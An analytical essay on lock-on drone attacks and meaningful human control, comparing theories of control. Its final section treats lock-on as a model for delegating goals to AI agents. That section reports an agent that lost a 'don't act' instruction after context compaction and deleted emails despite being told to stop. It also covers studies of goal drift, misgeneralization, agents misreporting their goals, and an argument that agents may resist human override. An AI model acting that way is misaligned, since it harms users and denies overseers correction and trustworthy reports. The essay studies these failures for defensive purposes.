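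The conference ended just before five on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian. States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. The Guardian attributes the collapse to Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to opposition from both the United States and Russia. Løvold's account of the sequence of events suggests that Russia played the larger part in the final hours, though the United States had helped to weaken the text earlier.

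Supporters of a treaty may now try to negotiate one outside the Convention, where no single state would have a veto. It would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States probably wouldn't join. Even a treaty built on paragraph 25 would leave most basic lock-on modules to the 1977 rules, because a pilot chooses the target.

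## How much judgment survives the handoff

US policy and the UN draft both treat a basic lock-on drone differently from an autonomous weapon because a person chose its target. This assumes that the attack is still the pilot's own act when the charge goes off, even if the pilot lost contact with the drone 18 seconds earlier. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. The operator judged the target properly.
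2. The weapon follows that same target until impact.
3. Nothing relevant changes between lock and impact.
4. The operator understood how the weapon might fail.

If all four conditions are true, the tracker only carries out a decision, and it matters little whether a person or software steered. But a pilot can't check all of them at the handoff. He can know how carefully he looked at the truck and what he has learned about the module, but he can only predict what the tracker will follow and who will walk into the road.

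### The target and the tracker

People often misjudge targets even without a tracker. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces. Humans made most of those misidentifications. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, uses the figure to argue for more AI in target recognition.

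If a pilot mistakes a bus for an army truck and locks onto it, his bad judgment makes the attack worse, but he is still the one who attacked the bus. The case is harder when a pilot approves a box on the screen without really looking, because then there is little judgment to hand over.

Some good test data supports the second premise, at least for missiles. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reports 22 flight tests of an upgraded Javelin, all with a proper lock and launch. All 18 shots at vehicles and both shots at structures hit. The other two, at a mock bomb-laying team in the open, missed, one of them narrowly. So a proper lock doesn't guarantee a hit, and both misses were against human targets, which are small and look little like a tank.

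Twenty hits out of 20 is a good result, but a missile that misses 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of it. The count also doesn't show what the missile would do with an identical vehicle next to the target, which is when its tracker is most likely to switch to the wrong one. There is no comparable public count for drone modules. The premise is therefore fairly safe for a lone truck in a field, but much less safe for one truck in a column.

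### The seconds between lock and impact

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, enough time for someone walking at five kilometres an hour to move about 25 metres. From 1,000 metres, the drone takes 36 seconds, and a car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour moves 800 metres in that time. In general, if a drone locks on to a stationary target from a distance *d* and flies towards it at speed *u*, something moving at speed *v* covers *d* × *v*/*u* before impact.

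The table adds a Javelin and an artillery shell for comparison. The shell's figures assume an average ground speed of 350 metres a second and a target 15 kilometres away. Real flight times vary a good deal with the gun and the angle of fire.

| Weapon | Time to impact | A walker covers | A car at 80 km/h covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Javelin from 2,000 m | 14 seconds | 19 m | 310 m |
| Drone locked on from 500 m | 18 seconds | 25 m | 400 m |
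| Drone locked on from 1,000 m | 36 seconds | 50 m | 800 m |
| Artillery shell from 15 km | 43 seconds | 60 m | 950 m |

A pilot can often see whether anyone is within 25 metres of a truck. A car 800 metres away on a side road may well be outside the picture, so with the longer lock the pilot has to predict traffic he can't see.

The risk that someone arrives during the weapon's approach depends much more on the place than on the weapon's speed. If people come past a parked truck at random, one every ten minutes on average, the chance that someone arrives is about 3 percent during an 18-second approach and about 6 percent during a 36-second one. On a market street where someone comes past every 30 seconds on average, the chances are 45 and 70 percent, and even a Javelin's 14-second approach would leave a 37 percent chance.

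A moving target makes the wait longer. Suppose a pilot locks a TFL-1 drone onto a vehicle at the module's maximum range of a kilometre. If the vehicle is driving directly away at 80 kilometres an hour and the drone is doing 100, the gap closes at 20 kilometres an hour, so the drone needs three minutes to catch up. The vehicle travels four kilometres in that time. This is an extreme case, since the vehicle would have to stay on a straight road and the tracker would have to hold it throughout. But it shows how a pilot could lock onto a truck in open country and hit it in a village, even with the tracker working perfectly.

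### Knowing how the weapon fails

A pilot who locks on to a truck in a crowded column has knowingly taken the risk of hitting a similar one only if he knows that the tracker may jump between them, not if he believes that a red frame guarantees a hit on the truck he marked.

This makes the fourth premise more important than it seems. If a boy runs out from behind a wall five seconds before impact, something relevant has changed, but the pilot may have had good reason to expect that nothing would. It would be odd to say that the attack stopped being his at that moment. A more plausible version of the argument therefore requires only that the pilot had good reason to expect the tracker to stay on the truck and the scene to stay the same. If he did, the attack is his, and so is the risk that it would go wrong.

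But someone can only accept a risk in this sense if he knows roughly how large it is. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon certify military AI systems before awarding a contract, so that the military knows under what conditions each one is most likely to fail. For lock-on modules, such a certificate might give how often the lock jumps to a similar vehicle at different distances. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published anything of the kind. Pilots may learn from experience how a module tends to behave, but a pilot whose video cuts out before impact often doesn't find out what the drone hit.

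### Compared with a shell nobody can recall

The best defence of lock-on starts from weapons that hardly anyone objects to. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, observe that from the first thrown rock until recently, nobody could stop a projectile in flight. Soldiers have also lacked a perfect live view of the target area since at least the catapult. A rule that required either the ability to stop a projectile or a perfect view of the target area would ban much of what armies have always used.

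Lock-on leaves more room for human judgment than most of those weapons. An artillery crew normally works from coordinates and never sees the target, while an FPV pilot is looking at it seconds before impact. The drone is also much more accurate. According to Work, half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from their targets. He warns that a blanket requirement for live supervision could push commanders back towards unguided weapons. It is hard to see why a pilot should be forbidden to use a drone that nobody can recall for 18 seconds if a commander may lawfully fire a shell that nobody can recall for 43 seconds.

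This argument is convincing about recall. A shell can't be stopped after it is fired either, so if the inability to stop an attack made lock-on unacceptable, shells would be unacceptable too.

A shell's errors scatter around the point someone chose, while a tracker's error can steer the drone accurately to something nobody chose. Gunners measure scatter by the circular error probable, the radius around the target within which half of all shots fall. If that radius is 100 metres and the errors follow the same bell curve in every direction, the chance that a shell lands more than *k* times that distance from the target is 2 to the power of −*k*². Half of the shells therefore land beyond 100 metres, 6 percent beyond 200 and 0.2 percent beyond 300.

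Suppose a crew fires four such shells at an army truck, with an even chance that at least one lands within 50 metres of it. A house stands 100 metres from the truck, and a civilian truck of similar build has just driven past and is now 300 metres down the road. The alternative is one lock-on drone whose tracker has an assumed 2 percent chance of switching to the civilian truck.

| | At least one of four shells lands within 50 m | The drone hits it |
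| --- | --- | --- |
| House 100 m away | 30% | Close to 0% |
| Similar truck 300 m away | 0.2% | 2% |

Lock-on reduces the danger to anything near the target but increases the danger to anything that looks like it. The drone is therefore far safer than the shells for the people in the house, but about ten times more dangerous for the civilian driver.

This also makes it harder for a careful commander to assess the risk to others beforehand. With artillery, he can draw a circle on the map and ask who lives inside it, but with a drone he would need to know which similar vehicles might pass the target in the next half-minute, and he can't get that from a map.

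Accurate artillery fire can also hit a place nobody meant to attack if someone enters the wrong coordinates. But a person made that mistake, and the record of the fire mission may show who, whereas a track swap can happen after everyone has done their job correctly.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) uses archery to make a similar distinction. A skilled archer who waits for a lull in the wind before shooting has meaningful control over the arrow. An arrow with stabilisers that return it to the path the archer set is no longer under human control in flight, but it still operates in line with human intent. A lock-on drone goes further than the stabilised arrow because it has no fixed path to return to. It re-aims many times a second at whatever the tracker currently identifies as the target, so it follows the operator's intent only as long as that identification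 is correct.

Based on these numbers, the drone is probably the better choice against a single military vehicle with some civilians nearby. In mixed traffic, the choice depends on the swap rate, which nobody outside the companies seems to know.

### Theories of meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a person doesn't have such control if they fire a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing why. A pilot who has picked out an army truck is clearly doing more than this. The theories differ on how much more is necessary and whether it has to last until impact.

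The US government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, prefers the term "human judgment", which people exercise when they authorise force before launch. Robert Work takes a similar position. His proposed principles allow a weapon to finish an attack without further oversight once a person has deliberately started it. But he adds that people must take responsibility for any significant uncertainty about what the weapon will do, which is harder if nobody has measured that uncertainty.

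One example makes the other accounts easier to compare. A pilot marks an army truck from 500 metres, the link fails immediately after lock-on, and the drone hits the truck 18 seconds later.

#### Responding to reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) presents the most developed philosophical theory. It sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. "Tracking" here means that the whole system, person and machine together, responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, not that it follows a target through an image.

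The condition draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Likewise, a system meets the condition only if it gets the right result and would have behaved differently had the relevant facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by looking for snow in the background. It would have mislabeled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

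One of the pilot's reasons for attacking is that nobody is standing next to the truck. If a child had walked up after the link failed, the pilot would have wanted to stop, but the drone would have carried on. The attack seems to fail the condition even though nothing went wrong.

That reading is probably too strict, because the theory requires only enough responsiveness for the circumstances and allows people to arrange those circumstances. A self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists can still be under control on a road closed to them. Similarly, a pilot who locks on only where nobody could reach the truck within 18 seconds has removed most of the situations in which the drone would need to respond. On this looser reading, the same module is under meaningful control on an empty road but not on a market street.

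The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. If engineers know that a tracker confuses similar trucks but think its use is the army's business, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the tracker, nobody meets the condition. This could easily happen with a cheap module that reaches the front with a short instruction sheet.

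Under this theory, a weapon can be under meaningful human control while its operator uses it to commit a crime, because it responds to the operator's reasons, however bad they are. The pilots who hunted civilians around Kherson had plenty of control. This result is sensible because control and decency are different things, but someone still has to decide whose reasons should count. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) observes that tracking is not value neutral. A drone that does exactly what its pilot wants may still violate his commander's orders or the law.

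#### Control over each attack

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats, Roff and Moyes (2016) list four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. People should act while their information is current and have some chance to intervene in time. Finally, someone should be accountable.

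The pilot's information is still current at impact, when it is only 18 seconds old. The pilot can't intervene once the link is lost, but Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene instead of a person. A drone that reliably aborted its attack when its tracker's confidence fell would partly meet this requirement, but that wouldn't prevent mistakes the tracker made with high confidence.

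They also insist that people apply legal judgment to each attack, at the level of the soldiers carrying it out. A general's order to destroy trucks in a district isn't enough. A pilot who marks one truck easily meets this requirement. But they rule out a weapon that moves from one attack to another without an order, and a tracker that leaves the marked truck for a different one has arguably done that. They admit that nobody has defined the limits of a single attack, so someone defending the weapon could answer that hitting the second truck was still part of the same attack, badly executed.

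#### An informed decision

Horowitz and Scharre want a definition that fits how armies already fight. Theirs requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure the attack is lawful. Designers must also have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and operators must be properly trained.

Fire-and-forget weapons can pass this test, because a trained operator knows how the weapon behaves and where its limits are. Losing the link therefore doesn't in itself make the weapon fail, and neither does a child unexpectedly approaching the target, provided the pilot had enough information when he locked on.

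This is the most permissive of the detailed accounts, but a Ukrainian or Russian module doesn't automatically satisfy it. The module may not meet the testing and training requirements if nobody has tested its tracker among similar vehicles and the pilot learned to use it in an afternoon. The Javelin, with its 80-hour course and long record of tests, meets them much more clearly.

#### Area and duration

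In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions already in use. These weapons circle over an area before diving at a target, and Bode and Watts concluded that they may make human control over particular targeting decisions "more nominal than meaningful". Fourteen of the 24 have modes for attacking people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in towns.

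Bode and Watts are mainly concerned about uncertainty over where, when and whom a weapon will strike, which grows with the area it covers and the time it spends there. The loitering munitions designed to attack people or armour can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours. A drone that locks on 18 seconds before impact leaves at most a fiftieth of that time for things to change, and it is heading for one truck. By this standard, the pilot has fairly good control. Bode and Watts also distinguish loitering munitions from homing weapons, which have little time or space to search.

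Critics would object especially to losing the link between operator and drone. Manufacturers often reassure buyers that an operator can "wave off" a strike if civilians appear, but the operator can't do this once the drone is jammed. Critics also point out that advertisements show operators deciding in calm, tidy surroundings, while a soldier near the front is under stress and may accept whatever the software suggests.

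Another worry is that armies used to accepting 18 unsupervised seconds may find 36 or 180 easier to accept. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield pressure will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and avoiding civilians. According to DroneXL, however, Ukraine keeps humans in charge of selecting targets for its deep-strike drones because these drones spend hours over areas where civilians live.

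### Where the theories disagree

The theories mostly agree about a lone truck on an empty road. They come apart when something goes wrong, or could have.

| Account | Empty road, marked truck hit | A child walks up after the link fails | The tracker switches to a civilian truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Controlled, if someone responsible understood the module | Doubtful, because the drone couldn't respond to the child | Not controlled, because the drone no longer served the pilot's reasons |
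| Roff and Moyes | Mostly controlled | Weakly controlled, with no way to intervene | Arguably a second attack that nobody ordered |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled, if testing and training were adequate | Still controlled, if the pilot was well informed at lock | Controlled only if the pilot understood this risk |
| Bode and Watts | Mostly controlled, since the pilot assessed the target just before | Reduced, because the pilot can't wave the drone off | Reduced, because nobody assessed the second truck |

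The verdicts in the table come from applying each theory to cases its supporters didn't discuss. Those supporters might dispute some of the verdicts, but the general pattern is fairly clear. For Horowitz and Scharre, a wrong hit can still come from a controlled attack, as long as the decision was sound when the pilot made it. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, an attack can lack control even if it hits the right truck, because the pilot may have been lucky that no child appeared.

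Part of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. The test of an informed decision suits the question of whether the pilot deserves blame, since that depends on what he knew when he locked on. The tracking condition is better for judging whether his judgment still governs the weapon at impact, which depends on what would have happened if the scene had changed. After the link fails, the drone is carrying out the pilot's earlier judgment, and nothing he learns from then on can affect what it does.

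In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed a much stricter standard, under which a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly suspending the attack. The example no longer meets this standard once the link fails. Horowitz and Scharre object that almost no attack in history has met it.

### What would change each side's mind

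The most useful missing figure is how often pilots with a working link call off an attack in the last seconds. Units that fly fibre-optic drones could count this from their recordings. If pilots turn away within the last 500 metres in one attack out of 1,000, losing the link in 10,000 similar attacks would cause about ten hits that a pilot would have prevented. If they turn away in one out of 20, it would cause about 500. A low rate would support Work and Horowitz, who think the decision that matters is made before launch, while a high rate would support those who want a way to intervene and would make it harder to defend using lock-on near civilians. Units would have to record why each pilot turned away, since many dives are aborted because of bad flying. A low rate could also mean that pilots weren't looking.

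How often trackers switch to a similar vehicle could change the views of both critics and defenders. Critics would have little reason to treat trackers differently from a Javelin if they chose the wrong truck once in 10,000 attacks. If the rate were once in 50, people who defend trackers on the grounds that trained operators know the weapon's limits would have to accept strict rules about where pilots may use them.

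Researchers could also ask pilots how often they think their module switches targets and compare the answers with test results. Close estimates would support both the fourth premise and the tracing condition. If most pilots thought their module never switched targets, many of them would be taking a risk they don't know about.

The case for lock-on also depends on what a unit would use instead. Work's warning about unguided weapons is strong if banning or restricting lock-on would mean more shelling, but much weaker if the unit has fibre-optic drones that can reach the same truck.

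Some people may believe that, whatever the numbers show, a person must be able to stop every attack until impact because a life is at stake. That view is coherent, but it rules out the Javelin and the shell as well as the drone.

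## Lock-on as a model for delegating goals to AI

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes several seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gun has to point at where the aircraft will be, and nobody can recall the shell if the prediction is wrong. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) saw a similar danger in machines that learn. He argued that if we can't effectively interrupt a machine, we need to know beforehand that its goal is the one we truly want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

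Wiener thought that stopping a machine takes information as well as a switch. A patient with healthy muscles will still fall over if he can't sense his body's position. A drone pilot whose commands get through but whose video has frozen has the same problem. So does the owner of Wiener's imaginary bottle factory, who could switch it off at any time but learns six months too late that he should have, after it has run at maximum productivity and bankrupted him with unsalable bottles.

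People now hand over goals to AI agents in much the same way. These agents are language models that can use tools, such as email or a code editor, and work through a task in many steps. A person states a goal, the software stores some version of it, and the agent acts on that version, often while the person is doing something else.

| Lock-on weapon | AI agent | Shared weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
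| Stored picture of the marked truck | Written instruction, or a summary of it | The machine acts on what it stored, which may differ from what the person meant |
| Drift | Goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal | Earlier errors feed into later steps |
| Track swap | Goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training | The machine works well but has the wrong target |
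| Lock indicator | Progress report | It can look right when the target is wrong |

### The stored instruction

Like a tracker that updates its stored picture, an agent can lose what it was originally given. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction.

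In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until she said so. According to her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which condenses the agent's earlier context. The agent lost the instruction, began deleting emails, and kept going despite several messages telling it to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that she told her followers she had to run to her computer to stop it.

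*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this incident into an experiment. An agent reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction until the session reached 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The software then compacted the text, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30.

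The summary dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37 percent), and in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8 percent). Losing the instruction therefore seems to explain most of the deletions, but not all. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

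Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

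This would not have shown up in test scores, which for two of the models were nearly the same however early compaction began. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build but 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. These agents mostly kept the goal and lost the limits on how to pursue it, whereas a tracker that updates badly loses the truck itself.

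### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, such as maximising profit. News stories and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards a conflicting goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, without ordering it to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget the agent invested in stocks that fit its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share it invested in them under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2.

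When the instructions only stated the profit goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted much less when told to completely ignore emissions. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64.

The researchers then replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the amount of text since the instruction was probably not the main cause. Instead, the agents seem to have continued the pattern of their earlier actions, although Arike and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive. If this explanation is right, the agents drift much as a tracker does when it stores a strip of road as part of its image of the truck and then matches against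 that image.

Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact results may be out of date, but inherited errors are still worth testing for wherever one agent continues another's work.

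### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. The researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which software earns a numerical reward for success. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

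"Get the coin" and "run right" had earned the same reward in training, so training did not favour the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of best strategies in every training situation. An agent trained that way may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere.

Another of Langosco's experiments is closer to a track swap. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The training hadn't specified whether the target was a line or something yellow, just as a pilot's click doesn't specify whether he marked this truck or any truck.

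It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 ways of training agents in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the gem result. It also found that a goal learned early in training could persist after the agent had learned a different one.

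A track swap happens during an attack, while a misgeneralized goal is present before anyone uses the agent. Testers can therefore find such a goal in advance if they think of moving the coin, but a success rate alone may not reveal it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. An agent running right will often hit the coin by accident, so the 59 percent is weak evidence that the trained agent was seeking it.

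Researchers can produce the same failure in language models. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave a model identical questions under two labels. Rewarding correct answers under one label raised accuracy there from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy under the other fell from 40 percent to zero because the model refused to answer. They had deliberately prepared the model to behave this way, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

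### What a progress report shows

An agent can describe its goal in words, so a supervisor should be able to learn more from it than a gunner learns from a solid frame. Arike and colleagues asked their agents to state their goals at the end of each run, and this was useful because the models that had drifted most also named the wrong goal most often.

It was less useful with the newer models. Menon and colleagues found that several named the right goal but didn't fully follow it. For example, they put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. A supervisor who read only the stated goal would have seen nothing wrong.

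Training could also make an AI's reports less reliable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on feedback may reward appearing correct instead of finishing the task. If a supervisor can't check the work, an honest report and a merely convincing one earn the same reward. A lock indicator can also mislead a pilot, but it isn't trained on the pilot's approval.

### Where the comparison fails

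A tracker can mistake one truck for another, but it doesn't plan. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes an agent whose user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. When the software compacted the agent's history, it wrote a summary that gave the next step as sending the whole list. The agent couldn't distinguish this invented plan from an established fact, so it sent every title it had found.

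Agents can also drift from an order in a direction that their training favours. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to put efficiency before security, but placed arguments for security in the code comments. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth of 12 tasks it broke the instruction in all ten runs. It drifted far less when the two values were swapped.

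Some of this disobedience may be welcome. In another of these tests, the agent was told to write passwords directly into the code, which is bad practice. People who use agents may sometimes want them to question an order, whereas a tracker that switches targets has made an error even if the new target is a better one.

A jammed drone flies on because no command reaches it. No tracker could have a reason to avoid correction, but a capable agent would have one if, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues, human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. This argument is theoretical, and Yue's inbox is weak evidence for it, since her agent may only have been finishing commands it had already started.

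The time scales differ too. A drone's final approach lasts seconds, while Salle's agents had 6 to 10 hours for a task, and the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold. More can go wrong in that time, but a supervisor can also check the work every half hour. The lock-on model therefore understates how much a person can correct, except for single irreversible acts such as deleting an email, which take less time than a drone's dive.

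The most basic difference is that a tracker locks onto an object, such as a truck, while an agent's goal is usually a state of affairs, such as a tidy inbox. Investigators can compare the tracker's frame with the truck, but a tidy inbox has no outline to compare. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to cut down trees that grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As the agent got better at cutting, it destroyed nearly all of them and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Its mistake was cutting too many trees, since each one was a legitimate target.

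### Lessons that carry over

A Javelin gunner checks what the seeker has locked onto before firing. A user can likewise ask an agent to restate its goal and limits before it starts, but a better check is to test the agent in cases where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a likely substitute would lead to different actions. Training can also include such cases. In Langosco's experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Yue had tested her agent for weeks, but on an inbox too small to trigger compaction, and NORDA's test on a lone SUV has the same weakness.

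Keeping the original mark also helps. *RECAP* (2026) keeps an agent's original task prompt after each compaction, as SAM2 does with its first image. When Wang and colleagues stored the user's constraints separately and added them back to each summary, more than 90 percent survived, compared with an average of 17 percent under ordinary compaction. But the 13 sessions with deletions after a repeated instruction show that an agent can break an instruction even when it is in its context. For irreversible acts, it is safer to put the limit outside the model, for instance in email software that deletes nothing until the user presses a button.

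The American rule that a weapon should stop or ask when it can't stay within its limits is a good one for AI agents too. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) applies the idea to CoinRun, training an agent to notice unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help. Compacting an agent's context into a summary seems to make it less likely to stop. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents working from a summary more often kept acting when they should have finished.

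But asking a question doesn't prove that an agent has recognised a gap in its information. Shah and colleagues showed a language model ten example sums, each with two unknown values, where the correct response was to ask for those values. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it still asked, "What's 6?"

The rule also fails if the software doesn't detect the loss. A tracker that has swapped trucks may still report a good match, and a summary that omits an instruction can look complete. But the software can record when compaction happens, so it could require new permission after each compaction before the agent does anything irreversible. In Wang's inbox experiment, enforcing that would have prevented the deletions in all 30 sessions, though the agent would have had to ask the user a question. If nobody answers, an agent sorting email can wait until morning, while a drone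 that has lost both its link and its target has to give up the attack.
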